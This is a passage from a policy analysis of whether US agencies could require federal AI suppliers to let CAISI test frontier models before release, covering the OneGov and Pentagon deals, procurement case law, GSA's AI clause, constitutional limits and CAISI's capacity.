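Making testing a condition of contracts might also make companies less cooperative. Developers now often give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and a company required to take part might supply only what its contract specified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supports CAISI as a place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House's voluntary commitment with AI companies "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

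Tillipman expects contractors to stay and bargain, but her examples show how hard they can fight over terms. Industry pressure narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and slowed it for years. Under a testing condition, most developers would probably still negotiate but be more guarded, so the contract would have to spell out any access that they now give CAISI voluntarily.

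Another concern is delay. Daniel Castro, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, fears that government checks before a launch would slow AI companies to "the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao quotes him in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, along with Janet Vestal Kelly of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, who called model vetting "welcome news" and argued that it could protect children and jobs. Carvao thinks that testing need not harm innovation if it is narrow, fast and led by experts, but that it becomes risky without deadlines, clear standards and a right of appeal.

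Even under the voluntary system, OpenAI postponed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June at the government's request, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026). A condition that required only access, with a fixed testing period, would not have to add much more delay. Carson's greenlight could, because a company that wanted federal contracts would have to wait for it however long the review took.

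Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm competition and innovation (Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*). Carson says his spending and revenue thresholds would address the competition concern by sparing small developers. This helps companies that stay small, but Khan describes evaluation as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much that matters depends on where the threshold sits, who pays for the testing, and how quickly CAISI could take on a new company. If a newcomer had to wait months for an agreement, the five developers that already have one would face less competition for federal contracts in the meantime.

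The James Madison Institute also fears that the conditions would expand beyond security. One administration might ask whether a model has guardrails against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The Department of Energy's clause on "Unbiased AI Principles" makes this fear credible, since agencies already use contracts to influence what AI systems say about contested subjects. The government's treatment of Anthropic also makes it credible. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk during a contract dispute, and the government ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court later temporarily blocked both measures.

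Carson proposes several safeguards against rigged testing. Reviewers from an agency that was suing a developer or in a contract dispute with it would have to step aside. The government would publish its methods and findings, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details, and the Government Accountability Office could audit the process. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common testing method and keep only the classified threat information secret, so that courts and competitors could see what the standard required. These safeguards would make it harder to rig a test against a disfavoured company, but they would not stop a president from ordering agencies to drop that company for reasons unrelated to its test results.

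## Which developers and models would a contract condition reach?

A contract condition would directly affect only developers that sell to the federal government or want to. Most leading American developers joined that group between June and September 2025 by signing agreements with the Defense Department and GSA.

### The deals of 2025

Under its OneGov programme, which began in April 2025, GSA negotiates with software companies as if the whole federal government were one customer. On 5 August, GSA (2025) announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from.

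The discounts started the next day, 6 August, when GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency. On 12 August Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini for Government from 21 August, and on 25 September xAI offered 18 months at 42 cents per organization. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would previously have paid $191,000 a year for ChatGPT Enterprise and would now pay $1.

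GSA's *OneGov IT* page lists different kinds of offer from other companies. Microsoft gave agencies its Copilot assistant free for the first year and discounted its cloud and office software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered up to $1 billion in credits. Perplexity charged 25 cents per agency for a research and drafting tool that runs on several companies' models. Meta's agreement gave agencies discounted access to its open-source models, according to *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*, although anyone can already download models of that kind.

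The Defense Department bought something closer to custom development. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. OpenAI's award, which the department had announced a month earlier, is an other transaction agreement for a prototype, a type of agreement that most FAR rules do not cover. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes all four as two-year contracts for prototypes, so the other three are probably of the same type. A testing condition that appeared only in the FAR could therefore miss all four.

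The department has committed far less than the ceiling, which is the most it may spend. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI was guaranteed just under $2 million at the time of the award. The contract database HigherGov's record for *HQ08832590012* still showed about $2.0 million in March 2026. By then, the department had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

### What agencies can buy in late 2026

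The $1 offers have ended. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its offer with a 27-month agreement that gives agencies half off the price of tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill for use of their models. GSA says agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum purchase. Anthropic kept its $1 price until the end of October, then moved to a similar arrangement with a 40 percent discount, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

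Anthropic's place in the programme was less secure than these dates suggest. One version of GSA's online list from spring 2026 omits the company, probably because the government had ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The 7 May version, in GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), includes Anthropic. Neither version lists Meta, and it is unclear whether agencies can still order under its agreement.

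The table sets these deals beside the developers' known agreements with CAISI.

| Company | OneGov offer in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | 2025 Defense award | CAISI testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, $1 per agency | Replaced; 50% off tokens to December 2028 | Up to $200 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude, $1 | Replaced; 40% off tokens | Up to $200 million; company in litigation with the Pentagon | Yes |
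| Google | Gemini, $0.47 per agency | Extended to February 2027 | Up to $200 million | Yes |
| xAI | Grok, $0.42 per organization | Original offer runs to March 2027 | Up to $200 million | Yes |
| Microsoft | Copilot free for first year | End dates vary by product | None among the four | Yes |
| Amazon (AWS) | Up to $1 billion in cloud credits | Runs to December 2028 | None among the four | None announced by May 2026 |
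| Meta | Discount on open-source models | Absent from GSA's spring 2026 lists | None among the four | Unsigned in June 2026 |
| Perplexity | Research tool, $0.25 per agency | Runs to April 2027 | None among the four | None announced by May 2026 |
| Moonshot, Z.ai (China) | None | None | None | None; CAISI has tested their models anyway |

All four developers with Defense awards already let CAISI test their models, and so does Microsoft.

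The companies a condition might add are Meta and Amazon. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as its rivals had. A contract condition would probably add little to that pressure, since an agency that lost its discount could still run Meta's open models. Amazon, which trains its own models, has more at stake. If the condition applied to every contract a developer holds, refusing testing would endanger Amazon's federal cloud business as well as its AI sales, and the same is true for Google and Microsoft. Whether Amazon's models are advanced enough to be covered would depend on the threshold.

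### Developers with nothing to lose

A company that sells only to consumers, or that has no product yet and uses its models for research, would lose no federal revenue by refusing pre-deployment testing.

A developer's customers might still press it to accept testing. Tillipman points out that a frontier model can reach the government inside an application, a managed service or a contractor's own tools. The Defense Department already gets some of its AI this way, and the CDAO describes models embedded in platforms such as the Maven Smart System. The Department of Energy's clause on "Unbiased AI Principles" applies to subcontractors at every tier, and a testing clause could do the same. Tillipman concludes that a model provider "may never sign a government contract" and still have to meet the government's requirements. The strength of this pressure depends on whether those customers could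 easily change models. A contractor that uses a model to summarize documents has several alternatives, and would more likely replace a reluctant developer than persuade it.

A contract condition would mostly not reach Chinese developers. CAISI has still evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, since it can test a model without the developer's cooperation once the model's files are public. A condition could keep untested Chinese models out of federal products, but it could not give CAISI access to them before release.

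Open models from American developers create a similar problem. Suppose a small contractor builds a federal product on a model that it downloaded for free months after release. The contractor has no relationship with the developer, and it is too late for CAISI to test the model before release. A strict condition would exclude the product even if the model were harmless. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a related concern: large technology companies objected to GSA's draft AI clause partly because it might exclude open-source AI. An exemption for models that are already public would help the contractor, but it would give developers of open models even less reason to cooperate with testing.

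### How much money is at stake?

OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). If the Defense Department had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have equaled 2 percent of this revenue. The roughly $2 million it actually committed equals about 0.02 percent.

The OneGov deals brought AI suppliers almost no revenue. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. At $1 per order, the suppliers would have earned about $120 in total. GSA's website lists OpenAI's price as $1 per user instead of per agency, but even a million users would have brought in only $1 million.

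A more useful measure is the revenue these users might bring in at ordinary prices. OpenAI says that over a million government employees use ChatGPT, including some in state and local government. At the old price of $191 each, a million of them would bring in $191 million a year, or about 1.9 percent of the company's mid-2025 revenue. If OpenAI sold subscriptions for all 3.4 million people whom the OneGov products reached, it would earn about $650 million, or 6.5 percent. That estimate is generous, because those people have a choice of several products and their agencies would not pay full price for many of them. OpenAI's revenue has also probably grown since June 2025, which would make these shares smaller.

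The sums are trivial for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A full $200 million from the Defense Department would add less than 0.1 percent to that.

On these numbers, a developer that thought testing would seriously delay its products or expose its secrets could afford to give up its federal AI sales. But a company that sells a $191 subscription for a fraction of a cent wants something other than the revenue, and a testing condition would threaten that too.

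### What the low prices were buying

The suppliers' low prices also got agencies used to their tools. Tillipman told a webinar in August 2026 that people tend to stay with the AI tool they have because moving is "such a pain". In a research paper that FedScoop quotes, she argued that a nominal price makes adoption look exciting and low-risk, while the dependence and the real costs come later. The FAR warns agencies about suppliers that offer prices below cost to win initial business.

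This dependence both helps and hinders agencies that want to impose a testing condition. A supplier that has spent a year giving its product away stands to lose its investment just as agencies start paying, but an agency whose staff have built their work around the product will be reluctant to drop it. Tillipman warned that the bargaining power agencies had during the promotion "will not survive renewal". OpenAI and Anthropic have now renewed, but agencies still have some bargaining power.

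The new agreements require no minimum purchase, so an agency can stop ordering from one supplier and buy a similar product from another. The threat of switching works as long as at least one good supplier accepts testing, and five already do.

A developer that refused testing could also lose business outside the federal government. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI's new agreement is open to state, local and tribal governments, and that the company says it extends access to about 23 million people. If GSA made testing a condition of the whole agreement, a developer that refused would lose this route to those buyers.

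Defence work may matter more than any of this. The 2025 awards were for prototypes, and a company that leaves at the prototype stage is badly placed to win the larger contracts that may follow, including classified ones. Tillipman also describes a presidential memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-11, under which defence and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. The requirement covers companies that work only as subcontractors. It is unclear whether refusing a test would count as such conduct, but a supplier's lawyers would have to consider the possibility. Private customers might also wonder why a developer had refused a test that its competitors accepted.

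Anthropic's experience is a reason not to overestimate this pressure. The company has continued its legal fight with the Pentagon despite having an award worth up to $200 million, and in October it still signed a larger agreement with GSA. A developer can evidently oppose one part of the government while selling to others, though a condition that every agency applied would be harder to resist.

### The product sold and the model tested

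CAISI tests models, but agencies buy products such as ChatGPT, whose underlying models OpenAI regularly changes. Anthropic's $1 offer promised agencies its frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released", according to its reseller, Carahsoft. If CAISI tested a model only before the contract was signed, the agency would soon be using a different one.

A condition that applied only to models named in the contract would miss any the developer trained later. GSA's announcement of the xAI deal lists Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, while its website lists Grok 4 and Grok 4 Mini. Both lists contain only models from 2025.

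A contract could define the models to be tested in at least three ways. It could cover only those that the supplier delivers to agencies, every frontier model that it releases to anyone, or every frontier model that it trains, including those that only its own staff use. For OpenAI, whose current federal offer includes GPT-6 Astra, the results would be:

| OpenAI model | Delivered models only | All released models | All trained models |
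|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in an agency's ChatGPT | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A new flagship that the public gets before agencies do | Covered only when agencies get it | Covered before public launch | Covered before staff use it |
| A specialized model sold only to private companies | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A research model that never leaves OpenAI | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

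A condition that covers only the models delivered to agencies is the easiest to defend as ordinary purchasing, because the government is checking what it buys. It is also easy to avoid, because a developer such as OpenAI could keep agencies on an older model that CAISI had tested and sell a newer, untested one to everyone else. Tillipman's comparison with accessible technology is weaker here, because AI developers already offer several models at once.

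A condition that covered all released models would close this gap and come closest to what the voluntary agreements of 2024 provided for. It would still not cover a model that a developer used internally for months to write code or do research. Only the broadest wording would do that, but it would also be the most intrusive and the furthest from anything the agency was buying. It would also need a careful definition of "model", because a developer may save and try out many versions during a single training run.

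The contract would also have to specify whose models it covers. The Defense Department's agreement is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and Anthropic's $1 offer was available only through Carahsoft's contract with GSA. A clause about "the contractor's models" could therefore bind a sales subsidiary or a reseller that trains no models. To cover the company that trains the models, the clause would have to name the developer and its affiliates. The seller would also need a written commitment from the developer before it could promise the government that the models would be tested.

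## Can the executive branch impose the condition without Congress?

The president can probably require suppliers to let CAISI test the models that agencies buy. A requirement to submit every frontier model they make would rely on the same statute, but a developer would have a much better chance of defeating that requirement in court.

The relevant statute is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to centralize federal purchasing and created GSA to do so. The president may "prescribe policies and directives that the President considers necessary to carry out" the Act, provided they are consistent with it (quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Delivers Boost to Presidential Authority Under the FPASA*). Because the Act's stated aim is an economical and efficient system of purchasing, a president who attaches a condition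 to federal contracts has to connect it to economy or efficiency. Courts disagree about how close the connection must be.

### What the courts have allowed

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In November 1978 President Carter set voluntary limits on price and wage increases to fight inflation. Companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they complied. A company that broke the limits could lose its contract and become ineligible for others, although officials could grant a waiver, such as when the company was the only feasible source of something essential to national security. The government expected the programme to cover about $50 billion of purchasing. Labour unions sued, and a district court blocked the programme.

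The appeals court reversed that decision six to three. Chief Judge Wright found a "sufficiently close nexus" between Carter's programme and the aims of the Act. He reasoned that contractors who held down their prices would charge the government less, and that slower inflation would lower its costs later. Agencies might sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder, but he thought the president could reasonably expect the savings to outweigh the extra cost. He warned that the ruling "does not write a blank check" for presidents, because it depended on the likely savings.

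*Kahn* helps supporters of a testing condition because Carter's limits applied to a contractor's whole business, including its private sales. The majority also accepted a prediction of savings without requiring proof. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concluded from the cases that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough.

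A condition must still be compatible with other laws. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed employers to do so. No federal statute appears to give AI developers a comparable right to release untested models, though Congress could create such a right.

Courts became more sceptical after President Biden ordered in 2021 that people working on federal contracts be vaccinated against COVID-19. Most appeals courts that considered the order found its link to economy and efficiency too weak, according to *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*. They also relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which Congress must speak clearly to give the executive branch power over matters of great significance. In August 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an injunction covering seven states,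 as *Contracting by Executive Order* recounts, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, holding that the doctrine did not apply and that the mandate was within the president's power, JD Supra reported. But Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the court vacated its decision as moot in December. A president defending a testing condition could use the vacated decision's reasoning but could not cite it as binding precedent.

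Biden's order setting a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers did better in court. The Tenth Circuit upheld it over a dissent. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled against it in November 2024, but three months later the Fifth Circuit called it "a valid exercise of the President's authority", according to Law360's *5th Circuit* (2025). That court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the major questions doctrine applied. President Trump revoked the order in March 2025, before the Supreme Court resolved the conflict.

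These rulings leave the law unsettled, and the outcome of a challenge could depend on where a developer sues. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* attributes some of the scepticism to the unusual breadth of the vaccine mandate, which required millions of people to get a medical treatment. It predicts that most courts will be reluctant to adopt reasoning that would invalidate generations of ordinary contractor rules.

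### Testing what the agency buys, or everything the supplier makes

The first possibility is that the condition covers only models that an agency will use. Wright counted quality and suitability as part of economy and efficiency, and an agency needs to know whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent on its network or trick it into revealing files. A breach would cost money to repair. Central testing at CAISI would also save each agency from building its own laboratory.

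The argument is weaker for weapons testing, which has little to do with how well a model does office work. The government could argue instead that it needs a dependable supply of models. When the Commerce Department's June 2026 order effectively took two Anthropic models off the market, any agency relying on them would have had to find a replacement quickly. Testing before purchase might have revealed the problem while the agency could still choose another product. This argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if officials could show what such a disruption costs.

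A condition covering every frontier model the supplier trains would include models that no agency will ever use. The government might defend this by arguing that criminals could use a developer's commercial model to attack federal computers, and that taxpayers would have to pay for the repairs. *Kahn* offers some support for this argument, since the court counted the indirect benefit of lower inflation. But Carter's programme was also expected to save the government money directly, because it was buying from the same companies whose prices it was restraining.

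The savings from testing depend on a longer chain of events. CAISI would have to find a danger, the developer would have to fix it, and the fix would have to prevent an attack on a federal agency. If courts accepted that chain, a president could use contracts to regulate almost anything a large company does that might cost the government money. Judges in the vaccine cases worried about similarly unlimited power.

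The broad condition would still be less intrusive than the vaccine mandate in some ways. It would affect perhaps a dozen companies instead of millions of workers, and an access-only version would leave each developer free to release its models. A pass-fail version would be much harder to defend. If a developer needed a "greenlight" for every release to keep its federal contracts, a court could easily conclude that the president was regulating the AI industry, which it would expect Congress to have clearly authorized.

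As a middle course, an order could cover the models a supplier sells to agencies and any successors it plans to offer them. This would cover most new flagship models before their public launch. It would not cover research models or specialized products for private customers, which would reduce the safety benefit somewhat but strengthen the order's legal position.

### Does Executive Order 14409 rule it out?

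A developer challenging a testing condition would probably cite the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes it in full. The disclaimer provides that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

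Those words do not prohibit a contract condition. They apply only to "this section", the part of the order on frontier models, so they do not affect the president's powers under the Procurement Act. They also do not authorize a mandatory requirement, but they do not forbid the government to use authority it has from another source. The listed activities do not include selling to the government. A developer might argue that "distribution" covers such sales, but a developer that refused testing could still distribute its model to everyone else.

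The unions in *Kahn* relied on a very similar sentence. The statute under which Carter set his wage and price limits provided that nothing in it authorized "any mandatory economic controls". The D.C. Circuit held that the contract programme was not mandatory in that sense, since nobody has a right to a government contract. It added that the sentence was irrelevant anyway, because the programme rested on the Procurement Act. The unions' argument would be even weaker against a testing condition, because the similar sentence is in an executive order, which Trump can amend without Congress.

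The disclaimer would matter if an agency could cite no other authority. A contracting officer who cited only the June order to make a supplier join the voluntary framework would be using the order for something close to what it disclaims. A president who wanted the condition to last would do better to issue a new order under the Procurement Act, with findings on how testing would save money or improve what agencies buy. But whatever its legal basis, a requirement for government approval before public release would look a lot like the "preclearance" that Trump disclaimed.

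### Competition law and bid protests

A condition that satisfies the Procurement Act could still violate the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. That law requires agencies to seek "full and open competition" and allows restrictive terms only to the extent necessary to meet an agency's needs. A term that excludes every bidder whose developer has not given CAISI access would be restrictive.

Agencies can lose in court when they enforce a president's contracting policy, as *MVL USA, Inc. v. United States* shows. Biden had ordered agencies to require project labor agreements, which set employment terms with unions in advance, on large federal construction projects. In January 2025 Judge Holte of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled that agencies had acted arbitrarily by relying solely on this policy when their own market research showed that the agreements would reduce competition. In one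 case, ENR reported, the Army Corps of Engineers had concluded that an agreement would not make a communications centre in Florida more economical or efficient, but required one anyway because of the mandate.

An agency that adds a testing condition because the president ordered it, and records no other reason, would be making the same mistake. It would need to explain why this purchase calls for the test. That would be easy if it were buying an AI agent that searches government networks for security flaws, and much harder if it were buying a tool that drafts routine letters. The agency would also have to check how many suppliers could still compete. It helps that five developers already have agreements with CAISI, but it would help less if only one of them offered the product the agency wanted.

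A developer cannot meet the condition alone, because CAISI has to agree to test its models. If a new company offered full access but CAISI had no staff free for six months, the company would have a strong case against an agency that rejected its bid, because the government's own delay would have excluded a willing competitor. A clause could avoid this by accepting a written offer of access and setting a deadline for CAISI to respond.

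Companies can challenge such terms through a bid protest at the Government Accountability Office or in the Court of Federal Claims, but winning one does not usually defeat the policy behind the term. Judge Holte's ruling applied to seven solicitations, which the agencies then had to reassess, according to Midpage's *MVL USA, Inc. v. United States* (2025). The court later refused to require the withdrawal of Biden's order or its implementing regulations, Morrison Foerster (2025) reported. Another contractor won a similar case in December 2025, but the policy remained in place, according to IECI.

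A testing condition could likewise lose protests over several purchases and still apply to all the others. Developers might also have trouble bringing protests, since generally only actual or prospective bidders can file them. A developer that sells to agencies through a reseller such as Carahsoft might have to persuade the reseller to sue.

Awarding points for testing instead of requiring it would reduce the risk. An untested product could still compete, so a protester would have to show that the agency had given testing unreasonable weight. That would be difficult if testing counted for 10 points out of 100, but if it counted for 40, the protester could argue that the agency had in effect created an eligibility requirement.

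### How GSA put an AI clause into contracts

Agencies normally have to ask for public comment before adopting a purchasing policy that would significantly affect contractors' costs or administrative work. By statute, they must generally publish the policy at least 60 days before it takes effect. In urgent and compelling circumstances, they can adopt it temporarily and take comments afterwards.

An agency can act more quickly through a class deviation, which authorizes its contracting officers to depart from the existing rules for a whole class of contracts before the agency writes a permanent regulation. GSA used one in 2026 to put a requirement from an unrelated order, Executive Order 14398, into its contracts with immediate effect. But a class deviation does not exempt a significant policy from the comment statute, so an agency that imposed a costly testing condition without seeking comment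 would give challengers another argument.

GSA's AI clause shows how the process can work for AI. The agency released the first draft on 6 March 2026 through its process for updating Schedule contracts rather than through formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). On 17 June it published a revised draft in the Federal Register, inviting comments until 3 August and leaving open whether a deviation, a formal rule or both would follow (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The new draft focused on government data in large language models, and GSA changed the title to match (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

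GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and then issued the clause as a class deviation, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause before that date and decide whether to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November. The agency has promised a formal rulemaking but has given no dates. The process took about seven months from the first draft to the effective date, with two rounds of comment and no new law.

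The clause gives agencies rights that a testing condition could build on. They can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and they can stop using the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed them to suspend use only until the supplier fixed the problem. The final version therefore gives the government more power on this point, although GSA softened many others.

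Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or worse at its work, or weakens its safeguards. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. An agency could therefore use the altered model for weeks before anyone noticed and reported the problem.

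The clause also requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to give agencies access to both the old and new models for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. The developer may already have released the new model to the public by then, so the access is early only relative to the agency's own switch.

The assessments apply to the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. Testers would therefore see the product with its ordinary safeguards on, unlike the versions developers often give CAISI.

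GSA's full March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), provides for neither pre-release access nor a role for CAISI. It mentions NIST only in connection with documentation that follows NIST's risk management framework. The detailed accounts of the final clause by Will, Zava and Wiley do not mention pre-release access or a role for CAISI either. GSA could ask CAISI to run the automated assessments under their existing memorandum, but it would need new wording to require access to a model before its public release.

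A CAISI testing condition would also have to apply to the developer, whether or not it handles government data, because only the company that trains a model can hand it over before release. The final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued in the summer comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". If a contractor licenses a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer might never handle that data, so the clause might not reach it.

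Between June and October, GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", exempted AI tools that contractors use only internally, and capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system at 25 percent of the affected order. Judging by the comment process, suppliers would probably push to narrow a testing condition issued in the same way.

### Constitutional limits and the Anthropic dispute

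The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one they are not entitled to. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech.

In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a law in which Congress required organizations that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the programme. A developer could argue that the government may likewise set conditions on the model an agency buys, but not on the models the developer releases to everyone else.

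A developer making that argument would first have to show that the condition burdens a constitutional right. Letting CAISI measure a model's hacking ability does not obviously restrict anyone's speech. The developer would have a better case if the government tested how the model answers political questions, required changes to its answers, or made the developer publish warnings it disagreed with. In 2016 a federal court blocked President Obama's order requiring contractors to disclose alleged labour-law violations, partly because it considered the disclosures compelled speech.

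The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far the government can go against a particular supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. The government then imposed the supply chain risk designation and the ban on its technology. Anthropic sued, and the ruling temporarily blocked both measures, but the litigation continued into the autumn.

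An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily buy from someone else. The measures against Anthropic went much further, because they also applied to agencies outside the dispute. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors, which might have to stop using its models in their government work.

In March, GSA released a draft of its first AI clause, shortly after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The draft would have given agencies a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. This turned the Pentagon's demand of one company into a proposed term for every company selling AI through GSA. Applying pressure this way is legally safer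 than targeting one company, because suppliers can see the term in advance, comment on it and decide whether to bid.

An agency that declined to award a contract because the bidder had not met a published testing requirement would have a fairly strong legal position. If the president instead responded to a developer's refusal to be tested by cancelling all of its federal business, including contracts that had never mentioned CAISI, the developer could argue that the government was punishing it. But a court might take months to agree. Tillipman observes that by the time the court intervened for Anthropic, every other frontier developer had already seen what could happen to a company that defied the government.

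## Does CAISI have the authority, staff and money to run mandatory testing?

CAISI would not need new legal powers for a contract condition, because the agencies that buy AI would enforce it. CAISI would probably need more testers, though. On a rough calculation, its current budget pays for enough people to test every major release from the five developers it works with if the releases are evenly spaced. If four models arrived in the same month, it would need about twice as many testers.

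### An office without a statute

No act of Congress establishes CAISI by name. The Biden administration set it up and Commerce Secretary Lutnick later restructured it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a January hearing. CAISI uses powers that Congress gave to NIST as a whole. NIST may do measurement research, develop test methods, help industry write voluntary standards and sign research agreements with companies. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

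These powers cover nearly everything CAISI does now, but none of them lets NIST require a company to hand over a model or fine a company that refuses.

A secretary who can set up an office by administrative decision can also rename it, change its duties or close it. Lutnick renamed the office and changed its duties in a single announcement. The annual budget gives it only a little protection, because Congress provided "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, which appears to set a maximum but no minimum.

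The office's priorities can also shift without any formal change. Earlier in 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said of CAISI's work on standards, "that's the focus that they should have", according to MeriTalk. In July Kratsios told a House hearing that the government had to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models". The two remarks are compatible, but a testing condition would depend heavily on the work described in the second. A multi-year contract would be safer if it named CAISI "or a successor that the secretary designates", so that a reorganization did not leave suppliers with a duty they could not perform.

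### Requiring a test and running one

If testing were a contract condition, the buying agency would handle developers that refused it. CAISI would only have to run the test and confirm that the developer had given it access.

The buying agency cannot order CAISI to test anything, so either CAISI would have to agree or the president would have to instruct both. CAISI also has no subpoena power. If its testers suspected that a developer had given them a weaker version of the model, they could ask questions and report their doubts to the contracting officer, but they could not compel the developer to hand over its records unless the contract gave the government a right to them.

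### The bill to put CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. A week later the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House. The bill would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment, although the entry for the table of contents in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

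The centre's director would set up a process for developers to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would also evaluate foreign adversaries' systems, work on defences against jailbreaks and model theft, support voluntary standards, and track how American and rival systems compare. Within 180 days, the centre would have to publish a definition of the "covered" AI systems that matter for national or economic security. Agencies could use that definition in their contracts.

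The bill would not make testing compulsory. It expressly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also bars every level of government from using information a developer supplies under these provisions "to regulate" the developer's related activities. A contract condition that required only access to the model would probably be compatible with this language, since the contracting officer would not need the findings. A pass-fail condition would invite a dispute over whether refusing a contract because of a bad result counts as regulating. The government would argue that it was choosing what to buy, but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence about procurement to the bill.

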